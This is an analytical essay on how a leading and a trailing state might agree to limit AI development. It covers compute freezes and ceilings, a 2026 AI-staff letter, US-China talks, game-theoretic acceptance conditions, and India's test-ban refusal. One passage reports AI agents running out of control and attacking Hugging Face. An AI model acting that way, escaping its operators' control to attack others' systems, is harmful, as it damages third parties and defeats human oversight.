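# Agreements to limit AI between a leading and a trailing power

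## What a limit means when one side is ahead

An agreement to limit artificial intelligence would commit two or more states to restrict how far or how fast they develop the technology. No such agreement exists. Employees of AI companies and some former officials have proposed one, or at least the tools for one, and in 2026 the United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI systems, opened official talks about the technology's risks. By recent estimates, the United States leads by roughly seven to eight months and has roughly ten times as much computing power, though analysts dispute how to measure either.

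The idea of a limit between rivals belongs to arms control, a field that took its modern form during the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, gave the field a lasting definition as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. Under this definition, the parties need only a shared interest in avoiding some outcome, even if they don't trust each other. Schelling and Halperin left open whether a good arrangement would reduce forces, change their type or even add to some of them, and a measure that leaves weapons unchanged, such as a hotline between two capitals, can also be arms control.

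Limiting AI by agreement is difficult because the two sides do not start level. Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would build a more capable system than the best it already has. The terms would be identical, but the United States would keep its lead for as long as the agreement lasted, and China would give up its chance to catch up. Suppose they agreed instead on a common maximum, set at the current American level. China could continue until it reached that level while the United States waited, and the American lead would disappear. When the starting points differ, no rule can allow both sides the same growth and also bring them to the same total. Negotiators can compromise between the two, but one side will still have to give up something that the other does not.

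### The basic terms

The *leader* is the state ahead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, and the *follower* is the state in second place. In 2026 the leader is the United States and the follower is China. The labels would switch if Chinese laboratories built the world's strongest models next year and stayed ahead.

The *lead* is the number of months since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. If the best Chinese model in December can do what the best American model could do in April, the lead is eight months.

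*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electric power that companies use to train and run AI. Analysts measure it either as a stock, in equivalents of a reference chip, or as an amount of work, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. For example, a data centre might hold 100,000 reference chips, and a training run might use 10²⁷ FLOP.

The types of limit can be illustrated with a leader that owns ten million reference chips and a follower that owns one million. A *freeze* holds each side at its level on an agreed date, so the leader keeps its ten million chips, the follower keeps its one million, and neither may add more. A freeze on capability would work the same way. The gap between what the two sides' systems can do would stay the same, but the lead measured in months would keep growing because time would pass without the follower advancing.

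An *equal ceiling* is the same maximum for both sides, regardless of how much each has at the start. Its level matters as much as its equality. If the leader has ten million chips and the follower has one million, a ceiling of four million would require the leader to give up six million and would let the follower build three million more. Under a ceiling of ten million, the leader could keep all its chips but not add any, while the follower could increase its stock tenfold.

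A *fixed ratio* sets unequal maximums in an agreed proportion, such as 5 to 3. If the leader kept its ten million chips, a 5 to 3 ratio would allow the follower six million. The follower would formally accept second place but could grow sixfold, whereas a ratio of 10 to 1 would write the present gap into a treaty. Whether a ratio favours the follower therefore depends on how it compares with what the two sides already hold, and comparing it with parity can mislead.

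*Breakout* is a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limit, for example when a state that promised not to train a larger model trains one in an undeclared data centre. After a freeze, the side with more chips can break out faster. If the leader has ten times as many chips as the follower and both use them equally well, a training run that would occupy all the follower's chips for ten months would occupy all the leader's for one. The follower therefore has to worry about the leader breaking out, even while outsiders suspect the follower of cheating.

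### The employees' letter

The most prominent proposal of 2026 came from employees of the leading AI laboratories, who in July published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement on the speed of AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 28 July, and the total has since reached 1,171. The statement came after an extensive security incident at OpenAI, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

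The signers reasoned that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make progress outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. In their view, governments and companies may therefore need the option of buying time, but each company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the means to slow everyone together. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

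The signers asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They named no date, capability level or foreign partner, and did not address who would be ahead when the slowdown began. The part of their case that also applies to states is the argument from competition. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment beside the statement that going slower would allow more time, "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

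Few of the laboratories' senior people resisted the letter, and many signed it. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. But no company committed in the statement to slowing anything, and signing a request to Washington puts very little burden on a firm.

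Washington's public response has been cool. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in talks with China, discussed the matter on television in September, after AI agents had run out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools. *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, in the Hong Kong financial daily 信報財經新聞, reports that he blamed OpenAI's management for the attack and said the laboratories could slow their research whenever they liked. The signers had denied that laboratories could do this. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in the same month President Donald Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Together, the remarks leave laboratories free to stop on their own but discourage the country as a whole from stopping.

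### What the two governments have agreed

Serious diplomacy began in May 2026, when Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the revival of talks to April, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that Anthropic would not release the model to the public. After the summit, Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep such models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

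In September, China and the US held what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the US used "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, while China used "AI". The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts in its report thought the working-level contacts were worth having (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

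The incident channel is the most concrete item on the list, but it still lacks detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), pointed out that the channel also comes into use only after something has gone wrong. He proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

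Both governments had promised the next exchange for November, but it is unclear whether they held it as a separate session. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models. Trump and Xi held that meeting on 19 November. But on 24 November Caixin still described the next round as due that month, and neither government appears to have published any result from a separate session since.

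The Shenzhen meeting did produce an understanding about military AI. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He was inconsistent about the scope in that interview, referring at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations. Caixin's headline on the meeting reported a broader statement from Xi, that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) observed that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

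Even if both armies keep the pledge perfectly, it restricts only how they use AI, not the size of a training run, the number of chips in a data centre or the ability of the next model. The dialogue also involves no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out. So as of early December 2026, no agreement between the two countries limits AI development in either.

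The United States, as the leader, already imposes one kind of limit alone by restricting which advanced chips American firms may sell to China. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent told the same interviewer that Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, was still the best China could buy under licence, that China's own chip industry was probably many years behind, and that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. The compute gap is therefore partly a result of American policy, and any Chinese negotiator considering a freeze would have to decide whether to make that policy permanent.

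### Whether to negotiate at all

Some supporters of the talks do not want them to become a bargain over limits. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, argue that technical experts from both sides should meet regularly without trading concessions. They would limit the dialogue to a few risks that both governments can treat as technical problems, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They would leave out export controls and any pressure on China to stop releasing its models openly, because Beijing would see such pressure as a backdoor attempt to hold back its industry. Red lines and restrictions on release might follow once the exchange had rebuilt some trust.

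The United States and China discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

Their model of success is the "parallel" action described by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. In 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side thought this wise in itself and did not make it conditional on the other, so they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI looks much the same.

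Schelling and Halperin would probably have called all this arms control, since their definition includes hotlines and informal restraint. The disagreement over the word matters less than the disagreement over reciprocity. Parallel action works when each side would choose the restraint whatever the other did. For example, few governments want a machine to start a nuclear war. Slowing AI development is different. *Pacing the Frontier* was written in the belief that nobody would slow down without assurance that rivals were slowing too, and an exchange that rules out conditional promises cannot provide that assurance. MacCarthy and Schonander may well be right that the two governments have too little trust for anything more at present. If so, pacing has to wait while the technology keeps advancing.

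Others want the talks to cover more. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, goes furthest and wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development in return for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also wants Washington to tighten its export controls, outside the talks, to keep the largest possible lead. That combination has obvious attractions for the United States, but from the American side it is much harder to see why China would sign.

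## Why a trailing state might accept a limit

A trailing state will sign a limit only if it expects to do at least as well under the agreement as without one. This *acceptance condition* also applies to the leader, so the terms must satisfy both states. For China, the present gap with the leader therefore matters less than how that gap would change without an agreement.

### The condition in numbers

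Suppose the lead is eight months today and that without an agreement it can go one of two ways. With probability p, the leader's larger stock of chips carries it to 24 months. Otherwise the follower catches up and the gap closes to zero. The expected gap is then 24p months. A freeze would hold the gap at eight. ("Eight months" here stands for the advantage that an eight-month lead gives today, not for the calendar lead, which would keep growing.)

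In the first case, each side cares only about its position relative to the other. The follower wants the smaller gap, so it accepts the freeze if 24p is at least 8, meaning p is at least 1/3. The leader wants the larger gap, so it accepts only if p is at most 1/3. If both have the same estimate of p, they can agree only when it is exactly 1/3, and then neither gains anything.

A freeze might also lower the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both countries, and it would spare both some of the cost of racing. If g is the value of these benefits to each side, measured in months of lead, the follower now accepts if 24p + g is at least 8, and the leader accepts if 24p − g is at most 8. With g = 4, meaning each side would give up four months of position to get these benefits, both accept for any p between 1/6 and 1/2.

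| Chance p that the gap grows | Expected gap without a deal (months) | Follower's gain from a freeze | Leader's gain from a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.4 | −1.6 | 9.6 |
| 1/6 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 14.4 | 10.4 | −2.4 |

In every row the two gains add up to eight, which is twice g. The shared benefit creates this surplus, so the surplus would be zero if g were zero. The probability p only affects how the two states divide it.

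The two governments may also disagree about p, and each will act on its own estimate. If China puts the chance that it will fall further behind at 0.1 and the United States puts that chance at 0.6, China needs a g of at least 5.6 months and the United States needs at least 6.4. At g = 4 both would refuse, because each expects its relative position to improve. Agreement would be much easier if each were pessimistic about its own prospects.

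Attitudes to risk can also make a freeze acceptable to both sides. Suppose each side counts a month lost from its present position twice as heavily as a month gained. The follower then weighs a possible loss of 16 months, counted as 32, against a possible gain of 8, and prefers the freeze when p is above 1/5. The leader weighs a possible gain of 16 months against a possible loss of 8, counted as 16, and prefers the freeze when p is below 1/2. Both therefore accept when p is between 1/5 and 1/2, even if g is zero. Nobody has measured p or g for AI, so these figures are only illustrative, but they help clarify the various arguments about China.

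### The relative-gains debate

Political scientists argued over the same problem around 1990. One camp held that states would cooperate whenever each stood to gain and they could keep cheating in check. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, replied that a state also worries about its partner gaining more, because the partner may later use the difference against it. He wrote a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds the difference. He expected k to be larger between rivals than between allies.

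In the example, the follower's gain from a freeze is g + (24p − 8) and the leader's is g − (24p − 8). Grieco's formula turns these into g + (1 + 2k)(24p − 8) for the follower and g − (1 + 2k)(24p − 8) for the leader. With k = 0, the range of p that allows agreement is still 1/6 to 1/2. With k = 1/2, it narrows to between 1/4 and 5/12, and as k grows it shrinks towards 1/3. Rivalry narrows the range because k magnifies the unequal part of the bargain, 24p − 8, while leaving the shared benefit g unchanged.

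*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) examines why states worry about relative gains. The states in its model have no inherent preference for relative gains, but they behave as if they did when the stronger side would lose little enough in a war to exploit its advantage. When war would be more damaging, the same states can cooperate. For AI, the question is then whether a 24-month lead would let the leader coerce or disarm the follower with acceptable losses. If it would, China has a strong reason to prevent such a lead and the United States has a strong reason to want it. If it would not, both can give more weight to g.

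Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern about relative gains blocks cooperation most when only two states matter. The obstacle weakens quickly as the number of states grows, because a loss to one partner counts for less when there are many others. But frontier AI is close to a two-country contest, the case in which Snidal agreed that Grieco's worry about relative gains was serious.

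### Reasons to accept

The most direct reason is fear of falling further behind, which the example represents as a high p. Chris McGuire estimates in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Chinese officials are also increasingly anxious that the United States could turn the model Claude Mythos against their country, at a time when Anthropic refuses its services to Chinese-controlled companies.

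A freeze would stop the leader as well as the follower, and China has no other way to stop the leader. Export controls restrict only the follower, and a safety protocol aimed at terrorists and criminals restricts neither government. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have described Anthropic's idea of a verified pause that would bind frontier laboratories in several countries at once. Such a pause would appeal to a follower mainly because the leader's laboratories would be verifiably bound too.

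Beijing may take the shared danger more seriously than outsiders assume. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that an AI system out of control could cause enough chaos to threaten the Communist Party's rule. It adds that the party probably expects such a system to come from an American laboratory under pressure from investors, since the party believes it has its own companies under control. This is an American think tank's inference about Chinese thinking, but public statements are at least consistent with it. Xi called for taking AI's risks seriously at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, Beijing's new international body, and Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said before the May summit that the two countries should check the brakes before setting off. If the inference is right, though, most of China's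 safety gain would come from an American halt, and Beijing could reasonably ask why its own companies had to stop as well.

Saving money is probably the weakest reason for a trailing state to accept a limit. Warheads earn nothing, so a treaty that limits them saves money. Data centres and models earn revenue and support other industries, so a government that stopped building them would save the expense but lose those benefits.

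### Reasons to refuse, and what Chinese sources say

On 30 August, three weeks before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster China Central Television, published what outside readers took to be Beijing's terms. Much of the post attacked Anthropic, and it noted that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had accused the company's programming tool, Claude Code, of sending users' location and identity data to remote servers without consent. The post set two conditions for any substantive discussion. The two sides must jointly separate "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition", and the United States must first prove that any rules bind its own companies by investigating them, publishing how their products identify users and submitting those systems to outside audit.

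The first condition is central to whether a trailing state would accept a limit. In the example's terms, Beijing was offering to talk about g but refusing to let Washington use g as cover to improve its own position. The post described the control that Americans proposed as "an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies".

The Center for American Progress thought the second condition was already mostly met, because state attorneys general had opened investigations into OpenAI and an Illinois law will require audits of frontier models from January 2028. That seems generous, since the post singled out Anthropic and asked for disclosure before the talks, and an audit in 2028 would satisfy neither demand. The talks still went ahead, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.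 Either the conditions were an opening position or Beijing did not count the meeting as substantive.

Chinese suspicion of arms control predates the debate over AI. According to McGuire, who names no texts, leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army have called arms control a "struggle" through which great powers protect their advantages, and have blamed Soviet concessions for contributing to the Soviet Union's decline. But "struggle" (*douzheng*) is a standard term in Chinese party writing for any long contest, including diplomacy, so the word alone doesn't establish that Beijing would refuse to bargain. China's record on arms control is mixed. It signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, though it had carried out far fewer nuclear tests than the United States. India, which was further behind, refused to sign.

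Evidence that a trailing state may prefer self-reliance is easier to find. In May 2026 the Commerce Department approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip by around ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Nvidia had delivered none by late that month. Trump said China had chosen not to buy because it wanted to develop its own chips. The paper puts more of the blame on the American terms. Washington would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese buyers fear tampering. The paper concludes that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, or to build critical infrastructure on a supply chain it does not control.

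If that is correct, Beijing was willing to go without computing power it needed rather than depend on Washington's permission. The example leaves out the harm of such dependence. Suppose outside control of its AI industry is as bad for the follower as falling another three months behind. The follower then accepts only if 24p + 4 is at least 11, and the lowest acceptable p rises from 1/6 to 7/24. An AI limit would need some form of inspection or monitoring, which China would probably see much as it saw the testing of its chips.

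The last reason to refuse is that China may expect to catch up. The Fudan researchers cite Stanford University's annual AI index, which put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. They add that Chinese companies supplied more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, and that China leads in talent development, patents, robotics and energy infrastructure. A government that believes this will think p is low, in which case a freeze would deprive it of the future it expects.

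### Whether pressure would produce a bargain

McGuire argues that China will not negotiate seriously while it thinks it can catch up. Washington could loosen its controls and hope for good faith, wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, or tighten the controls and extend its lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He favours the third course, arguing that once Beijing saw a wide and rapidly growing gap and felt threatened by American systems, it would value even modest constraints on them and would comply for fear that those systems would detect any cheating.

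The example supports the first step, since tighter controls raise p and a higher p makes the follower readier to accept. But above p = 1/2 the leader expects to do better by carrying on, so controls that pushed p past that point would lead the United States to refuse a limit that China was willing to sign. McGuire avoids this by asking little of the United States, and he concedes that China would have little leverage. The less the United States gives up, though, the less China gets from the agreement.

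If Washington waits until its lead has actually reached 20 months, a freeze will hold China 20 months behind. With g still at 4, China would accept only if it expected a gap of at least 16 months without a deal. If the gap could still only go to 24 months or close to zero, p would have to be at least 2/3. So the follower has more reason to accept a deal if it expects the gap to widen, but the deal is worse for it once the gap has widened. McGuire does specify a gap that keeps expanding, and his argument depends on that more than on the size of the lead. A leader could also offer to undo some of the pressure as part of the bargain, but McGuire wants export controls kept out of the talks. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, also wants them kept out, but because he thinks safety work that China did only to obtain chips would be half-hearted and would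 fail on a problem this hard.

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn doubts that China will feel the need to accept a limit. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to open all AI computing to inspection, and China joins because it would otherwise lose its power. In the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, 1a3orn grants the eight-month American lead but is unsure whether it will grow, whether it would bring dominance in every field, and whether China would notice in time if it did. China already leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A confident, rising power would have to change its mind within a few years to accept one of the most invasive deals in history.

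Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that if China caught up, or failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the argument that it would want a deal would be much weaker, but the United States would then have more reason to want one. He wrote that, more generally, "the party falling behind will have more reason to want a deal". 1a3orn accepted the point. It matches the table, where the gain from a freeze passes from the leader to the follower as p rises. But both sides must agree to a deal, and Kokotajlo's rule implies only that one of them will want it. At p = 0.1 the United States would gain a great deal from a freeze, but China would still refuse.

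1a3orn's third doubt is harder to answer, because the condition depends on what Beijing believes, and American pressure is confusing. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a Chinese reply to Anthropic's call for tighter restrictions, treats the company's warnings as lobbying to weaken its market rivals. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing observe that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's frontier AI as a strategic threat. Officials who think this way may well see tighter controls as proof that the safety talk was always about competition, which the first of the August conditions was meant to rule out.

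Pressure may also make it easier for the trailing state to do without a deal. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter essay, warns that controls could speed up China's own production of high-end chips and move supply chains beyond the reach of later controls. This objection is strongest if AI takes a decade or longer to have major effects, and much weaker if they come sooner. Another limit on pressure applies on any timescale. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, summarises the political scientist William Norris as arguing that economic pain will not make a state give up an interest it regards as existential, so the demand has to be small enough for the target to meet. McGuire's plan asks China to accept limits on a technology that he himself expects to reshape the world's economies and armies.

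### What the November rule has done so far

The new American rule on overseas data centres is a first, very early example of pressure in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced it on 15 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The bureau is part of the Commerce Department, but it said that the National Security Council and the Treasury, whose secretary leads the AI talks, had directed and written the rule. The announcement presented the rule as closing a gap in existing chip controls, not as a bargaining tool.

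According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which the regulations use to add up different kinds of chips. An Nvidia H100 counts for roughly 16,000 units, so about 750 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as a single data centre. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

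The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory that makes the Kimi models, expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. With a year between releases and nothing else changed, its newest model would be on average three months older than before. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that another laboratory, Z.AI, has delayed its flagship GLM-5.5. It attributes the delay to both the US chip rule and tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The reports appeared a week after the rule took effect, when existing operators still had almost three months to apply for licences,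 so it is hard to say how much of the delay comes from the rule.

The rule has had no visible effect on diplomacy. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Beijing has not broken off the talks or, as far as anyone has reported, offered to limit its AI development. A better test will come in February, when the Commerce Department has to decide how many of the licences to grant.

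## India's refusal of the test ban treaty

In 1996 India refused to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, although its first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954. India had exploded one device, in 1974, and had no declared arsenal. The five recognised nuclear powers had conducted more than 2,000 tests between them, and all five signed. Indian diplomats explained their reasons publicly and at length, so a trailing power's stated objections to a limit can be compared with its later behaviour.

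### What the treaty bans

Under Article I of the test ban treaty, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), each member state promises never to set off a nuclear explosion, for weapons testing or any other purpose. The ban covers explosions of any size and does not expire. A member state may still keep its warheads, build more of a design it has already tested, and study its weapons by any method that doesn't cause a nuclear explosion.

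One such method is the subcritical experiment, in which scientists compress plutonium with chemical explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Another is computer simulation, which depends on measurements from earlier explosions. A state that has tested only once has far less data for checking its models than a state with records of hundreds of tests.

*India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Mistry, 1998) explains that the ban most affects a state that has a basic device and wants a more advanced one, as India did. A state content with a crude Hiroshima-type bomb loses little because it can build one without testing, and a state with a long test record can rely on data from its past tests. The ban still restricts the states with long test records. John Holum, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that maintaining old designs was a long way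 from confidently developing new ones, and that the treaty would severely constrain or end several projects, including an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion.

### The argument in Geneva

Arundhati Ghose led India's delegation at the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty. According to the conference's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fortieth Plenary Meeting* (1996), she told delegates on 20 June that India could not subscribe to the draft. She said it banned only explosions and left the nuclear powers free to refine their arsenals at their test sites and in their laboratories. Some of them had continued testing during the negotiations, partly to complete new designs and partly to gather data for simulation. The nuclear powers had also blocked any binding commitment to disarm.

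Ghose developed the technical point on 20 August, in a speech printed in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1996). In 1963 the main nuclear powers had given up atmospheric tests but continued testing underground. She argued that, just as they had not needed atmospheric tests then, they did not need underground ones in 1996, because subcritical tests, simulation and laser experiments would lead to a new generation of weapons. A real test ban, she said, "should have fossilized the technology of nuclear weapons".

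American policy gave her some support. President Bill Clinton had accepted a ban on explosions of any size in August 1995, after a panel of US scientists reported that very small tests did little to keep the arsenal reliable.

India therefore wanted a treaty that would stop countries from improving their weapons, but the draft would have banned only one way of doing so, test explosions. Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* reports that India asked negotiators to drop the word "explosion" so that the ban would also cover laboratory work and simulation. Mistry points out that verifying this broader ban would have required inspectors to watch laboratories and test sites round the clock, which most governments would have rejected, and that India itself had asked for an "effective and verifiable" treaty in 1993.

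India also demanded a commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons within a fixed period, which would have made the inequality temporary. By August, Ghose said India did not insist on a particular date, only on an obligation that would start negotiations. Her complaint about inequality drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons while five kept theirs and promised to work towards disarmament. In May 1995 its members had extended that treaty indefinitely without obtaining a timetable for disarmament.

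### The clause that required India's signature

India objected most strongly to Article XIV, under which the treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. The 44 belong to the Geneva conference and have nuclear power or research reactors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*.

An earlier draft, of 28 May, had used a different list of 37 states, including India, that all hosted monitoring stations for the treaty. On 20 June Ghose rejected the draft and warned against any wording that would affect India's right to decide for itself. On 26 June India withdrew its stations, which would have taken it off the list. Two days later the chairman issued the list based on reactors, which again included India. Foreign Minister Inder Kumar Gujral (1996), in *Statement re: Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, told parliament that the new formula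 had appeared suddenly, after India had announced its refusal.

Ghose called the clause an attempt to deny a sovereign state its right of voluntary consent. The Indian government also feared that other states might use the clause to justify sanctions. US Secretary of State Warren Christopher offered a written assurance that the United States did not read it that way, but Gujral replied that one government's promise could not settle the meaning of a multilateral treaty.

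Britain, Russia and China insisted on the clause, with support from Pakistan and Egypt. Pakistan argued that if one country kept the right to test, others whose security it affected could not accept a one-sided restraint. That reasoning was sound for Pakistan, but the clause also gave India the power to stop the treaty from taking effect. The Geneva conference works by consensus, so India could block the text there too, and did so in August. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. Ghose told Inter Press Service that the adoption was a hollow achievement. India's UN representative, Prakash Shah, said his government would have let the treaty go forward if the clause had been dropped.

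### Testing first and signing afterwards

China and France, by contrast, tested nuclear weapons shortly before signing the treaty. France had not tested since 1991, but it tested six times between 5 September 1995 and 27 January 1996. China tested twice in 1995 and twice in 1996, the last time on 29 July, when negotiators had almost finished the text. Both signed on 24 September, the day the treaty opened for signature.

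The usual public counts, which differ by a few tests, show how unequal the signatories were.

| State | Tests by September 1996 | Most recent test | Position on the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 | Signed, never ratified |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | October 1990 | Signed, ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 | Signed, ratified in 1998 |
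| Britain | 45 | November 1991 | Signed, ratified in 1998 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | Signed, never ratified |
| India | 1 | May 1974 | Refused to sign |

When China signed the treaty, it had carried out about one nuclear test for every 23 by the United States. It had kept testing until it had done enough for the weapons it planned to rely on, and it did not need to match the American total. The other nuclear powers tolerated the delay, though Japan cut aid to China, and Australia and several South Pacific states imposed trade sanctions on France.

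India did much the same two years later. A government led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took office in March 1998 and announced that it had carried out five nuclear explosions on 11 and 13 May. Pakistan carried out its own tests later that month. The Indian government said that its tests would help its scientists develop a sound ability to simulate explosions by computer, an advantage of the older nuclear powers that Ghose had criticised. It also immediately said that it would consider accepting some of the treaty's commitments. In September Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told the United Nations that India wanted to conclude talks on joining successfully, so that the treaty could enter into force by September 1999.

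### What drove the refusal

The treaty's text had not changed since 1996. It still contained no timetable for disarmament, permitted subcritical tests and required India's ratification. If those had been the decisive objections, India should have kept refusing. Its willingness to consider signing after five explosions suggests that it had mainly objected to a ban before it had tested enough. This evidence is limited, because India was under sanctions after the tests and had reason to sound conciliatory, and it never signed.

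RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American ambassador in Geneva, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, pointed out in the Conference on Disarmament that India had always rejected regional limits, saying it would accept only global ones, and was now rejecting a global one.

Yet the gap in technology cannot explain why India refused the treaty in 1996, because India was just as far behind when it supported a ban in 1993 and 1994. It co-sponsored the 1993 General Assembly resolution calling for the treaty, and in 1994 it asked for a permanent ban on all explosions without making its signature depend on disarmament or a ban on subcritical tests.

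Mistry attributes the change largely to domestic politics. The extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty embarrassed Indian officials, who had expected the extension to fail or be limited, and the Chinese and French tests strengthened those who opposed any concession. The BJP campaigned on the nuclear option in the spring 1996 election, and a weak minority coalition took over in June. Opposing the test ban was one of the few things all parties agreed on. Mistry thinks India might well have signed if the negotiators had finished in 1994 or early 1995, when the government had a majority and no election to face.

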